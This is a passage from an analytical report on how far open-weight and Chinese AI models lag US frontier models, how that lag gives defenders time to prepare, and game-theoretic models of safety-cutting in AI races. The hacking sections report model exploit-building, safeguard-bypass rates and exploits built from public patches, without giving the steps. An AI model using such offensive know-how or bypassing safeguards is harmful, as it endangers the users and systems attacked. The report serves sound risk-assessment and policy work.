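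China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who estimates that the gap has narrowed from two or three years to two or three months since DeepSeek's breakthrough. The article gives no calculation behind this estimate. Neither China Daily nor CAISI is neutral, since the Chinese state owns the former and the American government runs the latter, but CAISI publishes its scores and explains its method, so others can check its work.

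Some of the newest evidence suggests a larger gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and the crackdown on distillation. This is a forecast, so the current gap could be smaller. The most recent lags given in months are for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months in September on a visual test based on assembling IKEA furniture. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar lag in cyber skills. Neither result measures general capability, but both are hard to reconcile with a lead of only weeks.

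### The margin among the leading companies

The race between American companies is much closer than the gap of several months between countries. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models.

Between August 2025 and March 2026, the top ECI score passed from OpenAI to Google and back twice. Google's second lead lasted two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February, with scores 0.6 points apart. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 156.2 in April, eight weeks after Gemini 3.1 Pro passed that level. ECI may underrate Anthropic, because Claude models tend to be good at things that count for less in a single general score.

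The companies are so close that the lead depends partly on who released a model last. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. Between releases, a company can seem to fall far behind. Measured against the trend in ECI scores from 2024 to early 2026, OpenAI ranged from 1.6 months ahead to 5.7 months behind, Google from 0.6 months ahead to 7.2 months behind, and Anthropic from 1.2 to 7.1 months behind.

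Meta is an extreme case. By February 2026 it was more than 19 months behind, because it had released nothing close to the frontier since its disappointing Llama 4 models the previous spring. In April it released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1, a level that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached only two months earlier. The 19-month gap had greatly overstated how far Meta's ability trailed the frontier.

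### Models that outsiders can't test

Release dates also don't show how far ahead a developer is internally. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as part of a programme called Project Glasswing, but its staff had been using a version since 24 February. Fable 5, a model of similar ability, followed on 9 June. Estimates of when Anthropic reached this level can therefore differ by three and a half months, depending on which of the three dates is used.

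It is just as unclear how long Mythos Preview stayed unmatched. scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161, with a range of 158 to 166. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days after Mythos Preview launched, and GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 159.4 is within that range. In CAISI's tests, the ordinary GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on four of nine benchmarks, though Mythos Preview was well ahead at fixing software. OpenAI may therefore have caught up in general ability within weeks, but not in every skill.

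Chinese developers probably needed much longer. scaling01 projected in July that Moonshot and Z.ai would each reach 161 in late December 2026, between eight and nine months after the launch of Mythos Preview. The trend for all Chinese models gave March 2027, or 11 months. Neither date had arrived by the start of December. But Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, only about three months after the Mythos Preview launch. They still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, which suggests that their tests miss something.

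Long delays between training and release predate Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If Mythos finished training in mid-February, as they assume, Anthropic took 114 days to release Fable 5. But Chinese companies also take time to release their models, so the true lag differs from the gap between release dates only by the difference between the two delays. If an American company waits four months and a Chinese one waits one month, the true lag is three months longer than that gap. On that assumption, Kimi K3 would be between seven and eight months behind instead of about five.

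scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing in the United States might account for about one month of difference. It also suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models in July because of legal uncertainty. Outsiders can't check this, and the companies can't see one another's unreleased models either. A leader may therefore race against a rival that is further behind than it fears, or relax when a rival is about to overtake it.

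### A defensible range

A reasonable estimate for 2026 is that the best open-weight and Chinese models were four to nine months behind the best released American ones in general capability. Six months is a fair single figure. Epoch AI's average supports the low end of the range, and CAISI's result for V4 Pro and the private benchmarks support the high end. Estimates of one to three months mostly come from developers' own results or from an index weighted towards everyday agentic work. They may help a customer choose a coding assistant, but they overstate how close the models are in general capability.

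Unreleased models could add up to about three months to the lag, which would make the range four to twelve months. It's unclear whether the lag shrank between early 2025 and late 2026, since some indexes show a large fall and others a small rise.

The leader's margin over the next American company was much smaller, between nothing and about three months for released models. One of Greenblatt's safety plans relies on a leading company having two to nine months to spare. Public evidence from 2026 suggests the leader's margin was near the bottom of that range or below it.

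## The time between a dangerous capability and wide access to it

A dangerous capability usually appears first in a few closed models. Defenders can use the months before an open-weight model matches them to find and fix weak points. The danger from misuse depends largely on how much of that work they have finished by then.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and still have time to prepare. The buffer can begin before the capability exists, if tests show that the capability is coming. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access or by forecasting the capability earlier, for instance with trials of how much a model helps novices make biological weapons.

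This can be written as a simple calculation:

preparation time = warning + diffusion lag

time exposed = time the defences need − preparation time

Suppose defenders see a capability coming three months before any model has it, and an open model has it six months after the first model does. The defenders then have nine months to prepare before the capability is widely available. If their defences take eight months to build, they will be ready in time. If the defences take a year, attackers will have the capability for three months before they are ready. Defenders can fix the most important systems first, so the danger during those three months also depends on which systems they leave until last.

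The lag can shrink or vanish without warning. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request. Toner also worries that a new technique could suddenly make models already in public hands much better at hacking, which would leave defenders with no lag.

### What defenders can do in the meantime

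Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from AI through five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, which leads to wider damage. Refusing dangerous requests or keeping a model private acts on the first two stages. "Adaptation" covers everything that reduces harm once the capability has spread.

In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company could make its employees' contact details harder to find, so the criminal has fewer targets. It could train staff to recognise such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. It could also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign government that buys the stolen files learns less from them. Similar measures against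 attacks on power or water systems include backup generators in hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid.

Some of these measures need no AI, but the lag makes AI more useful to defenders. While defenders have better models than most attackers, they can find and fix flaws before those attackers' models can exploit them. Getting the fixes installed may still be slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

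Fast progress makes adaptation harder even if the lag stays at six months, because more new dangers can arise in that time. Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if society faced several new kinds of attack, economic disruption and a possible loss of control of AI all within a few years.

### How long the lag is in hacking

Among dangerous skills, hacking is the one whose lag researchers have measured best. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured the lag for two open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

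One part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. AISI rated 18 as suitable for someone technical with little hacking experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier.

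The other part used simulated computer networks. In one, called The Last Ones, the model has to complete 32 steps to take over a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in hacking even when it was released.

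CAISI, the American testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In October, Epoch AI used an index based on hacking tests and found a longer lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

| Test | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 5 |
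| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4 Pro | At least 7 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6–7 |

AISI concludes that the lag has narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. That may be right, but the ranges overlap, and Epoch AI's newer figure fits either one. V4 Pro's result on The Last Ones, a simulated network, also falls at or beyond the top of the newer range. AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has fewer of them, but they require a long series of steps, as a real attack does.

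In its study, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also warns that the results don't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking skill that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, or how far open models lag in other fields.

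CAISI's scores show how large that jump was. In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. But CAISI had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers can't do. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to build an attack in the ten V8 tasks CAISI used to check its safeguards. Anyone who runs the model privately can also remove its refusals.

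Open models are also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Many of those attempts might fail at the same step, but an attacker with many possible victims needs only a few to succeed.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

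In April 2026, Anthropic tried to use the lag for defence. It gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, because the model could build complete attacks on software by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

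On 14 August, just over four months after the Mythos Preview launch, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so good at exploiting flaws that it planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It released the weights later that month. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past those safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in this comparison, but CAISI had also found weak safeguards in the previous GLM model.

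Defenders thus had less than five months between the launch of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3, an open model with the same kind of skill. It's less clear that GLM-5.3 is as skilled as Mythos Preview. If it was six to seven months behind the frontier when it was released, in line with Epoch AI's figure, it matches the frontier of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model.

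Closed models have since become more capable. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which AISI describes as a weakly defended network. AISI then built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, with their safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one could have this skill by July 2027, counting from AISI's announcement on 1 December.

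### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had made the discoveries separately in the preceding months, while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and kept their methods secret. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

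The obvious defence is to switch to the newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to switch their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Three days before the announcement, eight large technology companies backed the government's call for everyone to switch as soon as possible. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which contains their message, sets no deadline.

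The period from 5 December to the end of June is just under seven months, about as long as the longer estimates of the hacking lag. If an open model could find the same weaknesses after seven months, a company that finished at the end of June would have done so a few days earlier. If it took only four months, the company would be exposed for almost three months, starting in early April.

This comparison is rough, partly because the companies are keeping the dates of their discoveries secret. If they made the discoveries in September, rivals may already be three months closer to repeating them, while the end of June is just as far away. But these models were unreleased, so open models may take longer to match them than the usual lag suggests.

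The ability to find new weaknesses in mathematics may also be much harder to copy than the skills measured by a hacking test. But rivals now know that such weaknesses exist. Two companies found them separately, which suggests that a third with a similar model could too.

The deadline covers only two companies, both with expert staff and early knowledge of the problem. A hospital or a small bank may take much longer to switch. Switching also can't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored. If the weaknesses affect the encryption of those messages, an attacker who learns of the weaknesses in 2028 could still read what people sent in 2026.

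### Why the same lag helps less in biology

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but a new vaccine has to go through trials, be manufactured, and be given to people. Toner's suggestions for biology include vaccines against every kind of flu, drugs that work against many viruses, and better systems for detecting outbreaks. Such projects could take years. Others, such as stockpiling masks or checking orders for synthetic DNA, could be much quicker.

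The table gives illustrative figures in months for defenders who start work only when the first model has the capability.

| Defence | Time needed | Exposed with a 6-month lag | Exposed with a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing one popular program | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Securing a hospital's network | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Developing and producing new vaccines | 60 | 54 | 48 |

Doubling the lag protects the hospital completely, but it shortens the time people are exposed without vaccines by only a ninth. An early warning therefore matters more in biology than a few extra months of lag. In 2025, Toner thought the warning had already come, because OpenAI had written that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. If defenders had started a five-year vaccine programme then, most of the work would still remain at the end of 2026.

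None of these studies measured a lag for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards, not that it is more skilled at biology.

### Whether attackers need better models

Some security experts doubt that lack of access to a powerful model holds most attackers back. Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that criminals want easy money and can still get it by exploiting flaws that are years old. They use AI to write deceptive emails and copy websites, but Sanabria had seen little evidence by September that they were routinely using it to find new flaws. He expects them to adopt AI quickly if it can carry out a whole attack for them.

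A few weeks before writing *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been an open model in April. At the time, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public sign of new harm. Lambert also notes that finding a flaw is only one step, since an attacker with a way into a browser still has to get people to visit a malicious website. Then a wave of serious flaws came to light in October. Lambert largely stands by the argument but is now nervous about it, and thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

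A quiet month is weak evidence, because attackers need time to learn a new tool. The month could also have been quiet because the capability was harmless or because the defenders who had used Mythos Preview since April had already repaired the most dangerous flaws. The criminals Sanabria describes avoid extra work because they want money, but a terrorist group that wants to shut down a power grid may lack only the skill.

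Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. It also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. If criminals can still profit from old flaws, many organisations are already slow to install security fixes, and they will need more time to prepare than the lag gives them.

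Repairs can even help attackers for a while. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code for a security fix before it sends the update to users. Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used such fixes to identify the flaws they repaired, then built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A user could have lost private files and saved passwords just by visiting a malicious page. Each of the thousands of flaws that defenders find during the lag could give attackers a similar opening if the fix becomes public before users have the update.

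## Race models in which rivals and margin set how much safety is given up

The diffusion lag matters mostly for misuse. The leader's margin affects how much safety work a developer does before it finishes a more powerful system. Researchers have used game theory to study this decision since 2013. Their models can show which conclusions depend on one assumption and which hold up in otherwise very different models. They can't show how likely a catastrophe is, because the researchers choose most of the numbers themselves.

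### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Because the disaster comes from the winner's own system, the model covers misalignment and accidents but leaves out misuse.

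A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning would therefore give it slightly less than s − Δ on average, while letting the leader win would give it s(1 − e). It gains by cutting corners only if:

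s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/e, capped at 1, before the second team has a reason to challenge it. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With enmity of 0.5 and a margin of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. With a margin of 0.5, its safety is 1 and the chance of disaster is zero. A larger margin makes no further difference. If enmity rose to 1, a margin of 0.5 would give a safety level of only 0.5.

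The formula expresses the leader's margin as a fraction of the delay that complete safety would cause. In the earlier example, the leader is 2 months ahead of a domestic rival and 8 months ahead of a foreign one. If complete safety would delay its project by 12 months, its margin is 2/12, and with enmity of 0.5 its safety is 0.33. Merging the two domestic companies would raise the margin to 8/12, enough for complete safety at the same enmity. But enmity towards the foreign rival may be greater. If it were 1, safety would be 0.67, twice the level before the merger.

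Takeoff speed doesn't appear in the formula. It could still matter indirectly, by changing how many months of delay complete safety would cost.

### How extra teams shrink the margin

Adding teams leaves the formula unchanged but tends to reduce the leader's margin. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. The capabilities of n teams divide this range into n + 1 gaps of equal average size, so the expected margin between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1). The table uses the paper's risk formula with μ = 1 and enmity = 0.5.

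| Teams | Expected margin | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 82% |

Going from two teams to five halves the expected margin. With two teams, the risk is higher than the 33% found by putting the expected margin of 0.33 into the safety formula, because some races have a margin above 0.5 and the excess adds no safety.

A larger μ means capability matters more than cutting corners. If μ were 5, the risk would fall to 10% with two teams and to 22% with five.

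Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but by their formula the benefit depends on which teams merge. Merging the first and second teams widens the leader's margin, while merging the third and fourth has no effect unless it creates a stronger challenger, which makes the leader less safe. Likewise, dozens of Chinese companies several months behind would affect the leader's safety less than one American rival a few weeks behind.

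### When knowing more raises the risk

In practice, teams may not know how capable their rivals are. If each team knows only its own capability, x, its safety in equilibrium is x/(e(n − 1) + 1), capped at 1. If teams don't even know their own capability, they all choose a safety level of μ/(en), again capped at 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

| Setting | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
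|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, μ = 3, enmity 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 teams, μ = 3, enmity 1 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. Such a team must assume it may well win, in which case its own lack of care could cause the disaster. A team that learns it is weak has less to lose from reducing safety, because it probably wouldn't have won anyway. Stronger teams then reduce safety too, to stay ahead of it.

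Depending on the setting, it can be worse for teams to know only their own capability or to know everyone's. When teams know only their own, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, which means all the teams are weak. When they know everyone's, the winner is reckless whenever the second team is close behind, even if both are strong. As μ grows, it becomes very unlikely that all the teams are weak, but near-ties remain fairly common.

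If teams can't see each other's capabilities, the true margin doesn't affect how much safety they choose. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.53, whether its rival's capability is 0.1 or 0.79. With five teams, it chooses 0.27. When μ is high, adding rivals can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to have a low capability. At a μ of 5 and the same enmity, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

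Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Companies now compare their models on public tests every few weeks and know much more, so complete ignorance, the safest of the three conditions, probably no longer holds.

### Adding luck

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. The chance that the first of two states wins is:

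1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here k is a state's capability minus its safety, and m is "decisiveness", or how reliably the state with the higher k wins. A state whose k is 0.1 higher wins 62% of the time when m is 5 and 99% of the time when m is 50.

Luck makes a close race less dangerous because a team gains less by cutting corners. Under the original formula, tied teams take no precautions. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, luck matters less as m rises. Solving their equations for a tie with enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.8 when m is 5 and 0.08 when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, so the original formula is the special case with no luck.

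Luck also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. In one set of simulations, this knowledge made a race safer when m was below about 6 and more dangerous when m was higher. Knowing that a rival is far ahead or far behind makes a race safer, and if luck matters enough, this outweighs the danger of discovering a near-tie.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. An honest count might have prevented much of the race. By contrast, the launch of the Sputnik satellite revealed that the Soviet Union was a close rival, which pushed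 the Americans to hurry their own delayed satellite programme.

These cases were picked to illustrate the model, so they don't test it. They are also better evidence of how much effort governments put into a race than of how many precautions governments drop.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's experiments can cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, because the other's carelessness may cause a disaster anyway, so both choose less safety.

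### Laggards that would rather gamble

In the models described so far, a wide margin makes the leader safer, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a wider gap can also make a race more dangerous. In its model, two states gradually learn how a technology works. In each period, a state can wait or try to use the technology with its current knowledge. It can also choose a weaker version that it understands better, which is less likely to cause a disaster but also less likely to win the race.

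A gap is safer than a tie when the laggard is too weak to win or doesn't mind losing very much, because it then waits. But a laggard that hates losing and has a reasonable chance of success may gamble at once, because it expects the leader to win if it waits. In one example, using a technology at the limit of one's knowledge carries an 11% risk of disaster, and using a version one step below that limit carries a 1% risk. The laggard has to accept the 11% risk to get a capability that it could use at a 1% risk if it caught up, so in such cases a tie is safer than a gap.

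The original model can't produce this result because, in it, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and a laggard far enough behind gives up. The safety of a wide margin therefore depends partly on whether the laggard can do serious damage with a less advanced system.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also helps explain why laggards are tempted to race. In its model, two countries each choose between racing and a moratorium. Suppose the leader's advantage is set at 0.1, luck matters just as much, and the leader has a 73% chance of winning if both stop. By the paper's formulas, that chance rises to 92% if only the leader races and falls to 38% if only the laggard does. Suppose also that racing carries a 15% risk of disaster, in line with the safety level the paper assumes for a country that races, and that losing safely is worth half as much as winning. The leader then expects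 a payoff of about 0.87 from a moratorium and 0.82 from racing alone, so it would rather stop. The laggard expects 0.63 from a moratorium and about 0.7 from racing alone, so it would break the agreement. If losing safely were worth 80% as much as winning, both would prefer to stop.

Experiments with people give similar results. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play a similar race game, taken from earlier research by Domingos and Han. The game lasts nine rounds on average. In each round, a player earns 2 to 2.4 points for unsafe development or 0.6 to 1 for safe development, but every unsafe choice raises the player's own risk of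 disaster at the end of the game.

These results only weakly support Stafford and colleagues' picture of the frustrated laggard. A player in a game risks only points, and in Domingos and Han's version the danger falls only on whoever took the risk. A government may be more careful when deciding whether to risk a disaster that would also kill its own citizens.

### Deals that need the right gap

Instead of racing, a leader could share some of its discoveries in return for the laggard's promise to stop its own research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a deal. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they don't build bombs. In the model, both sides benefit from ordinary advances in AI, but the first to reach "transformative AI" wins a much larger prize. If either side breaks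 the deal, both go back to racing.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the laggard refuses the deal if it is only one discovery behind, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses, because the laggard poses little threat. The two sides can agree only when the gap is exactly two discoveries, which Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks effect".

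The effect occurs only when the final prize is large and the benefits of ordinary advances are moderate. If those benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal, and if they are very large, no gap prevents a race.

Sharing technology with a laggard sometimes persuades it to stop racing when paying it would not. If the leader pays money, it keeps pulling ahead, and once the laggard can't catch up, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats.

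Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that two companies might slow down even without such a deal. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the more capable company gets ahead of it. A leader may pause and let its rival catch up, because the two can then advance together at the pace of safety research. But the leader will pause only if it expects the rival to slow down in turn. In one example, if the rival never slows down, the leader earns about 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing.

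Information helps in this model because it lets companies detect cheating. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, and a company's new models stay hidden for six months. A company that secretly stops limiting its development to the pace of safety research can gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Restraint is harder to sustain when models stay hidden for longer.

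This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once. Knowing more can lead them to cut corners, and they have no later chance to punish a rival for doing so. Real companies release many models and can react to each other, so the case for secrecy is weaker than that model suggests. It may still apply near the end of a race, when little time is left to react.

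### Whether fear of disaster slows the race

The models also disagree about whether racers slow down when the danger is greater. Fudenberg and Koh find that both companies race when the danger is low, but that a race in which both always go at full speed can't last when the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, the companies may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

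*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, the race is a contest to move first, and the catastrophe cancels out of each racer's decision because it would hit both. This makes sense if holding back only lets a rival cause the same disaster, but less so if one racer's restraint makes a disaster less likely or persuades the other to slow down, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

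Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, assume that competitors copy whatever has worked for others. Each competitor can always take precautions, never take them, or start out careful and then do what its rival did in the previous round. Let v be how many times faster unsafe development is, and p the chance that a developer that is always unsafe suffers a disaster. When the prize is near:

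- The group does better if everyone is careful when p is above 1 − 1/v.
- Careful behaviour spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, the competitors would do better if all were careful, but recklessness spreads anyway. In the simulations, 81% of competitors were reckless when p was 75%, and none were when p was 90%. Adding competitors widens the range in which recklessness spreads. If the prize is far away, copying a rival's caution works much better, even when unsafe development is hard to detect.

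Han and colleagues also warn that regulation could do harm when p is below the lower threshold, since speed is then worth the risk. But they count only the competitors' gains and losses, and a 30% chance of disaster might be acceptable to the developers but terrible for everyone else.

### More labs and a faster takeoff

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models identical labs, so none has a margin over the others. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Adding a lab still intensifies the race, because there is one more rival to take the prize from and each lab counts a smaller share of the danger as its own.

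| Labs | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the figures for three labs, 18 months and 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model to reproduce them, so they aren't findings. The direction of the change matters more than its size, but even the direction partly depends on Gan's assumption that adding labs doesn't by itself add danger. If each lab brings its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

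The model also makes it harder to separate takeoff speed from distribution. Going from two labs to three shortens takeoff from 28 months to 18, and a common rule would lengthen it to almost six years. If this is even roughly right, takeoff speed depends partly on the number of rivals. Someone who saw that fast takeoffs were more dangerous might then blame speed for harm that began with competition.

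### Which conclusions survive weaker assumptions

The original model has one prize, but second place in AI is also worth a lot of money, and companies earn revenue long before anyone reaches the finish. A better second place amounts to lower enmity in the model. If enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, a leader with a margin of 0.2 can maintain a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. Gan similarly finds that halving how strongly the prize depends on arriving early cuts the risk from 75% to 49%. Close rivals still reduce safety, but by less. Stafford and Trager show that a wide margin may not end the race, because a laggard may keep going however far behind it is if the benefits along the way are large enough.

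In the original model, all safety work slows a team down. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company may lose customers to a less careful competitor if it delays a release for more testing. But some safety work also improves the product, since customers want a coding assistant that follows their instructions. If teams could reach 30% of complete safety without slowing down, tied teams would choose a safety level of 0.3 instead of 0. The margin would then affect only the precautions that take extra time, which may include the most important ones.

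More productive safety research also helps less than expected, because competitors respond by going faster. In Gan's model, a 25% improvement would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their old pace, but they speed up and the risk falls only to 66%. Stafford and colleagues find cases in which the total risk goes up. In one, two states that had held back from using the most powerful version would both use it if the danger of doing so fell from 21% to 16%.

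**Known capabilities.** When rivals' best models are hidden, a leader acts on the margin it believes it has. Fear that Germany was building an atomic bomb drove the Manhattan Project, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. The formula can still describe what a leader does if Δ is the leader's own estimate of its margin, but a measured gap between released models may then be a poor guide to how careful the leader is.

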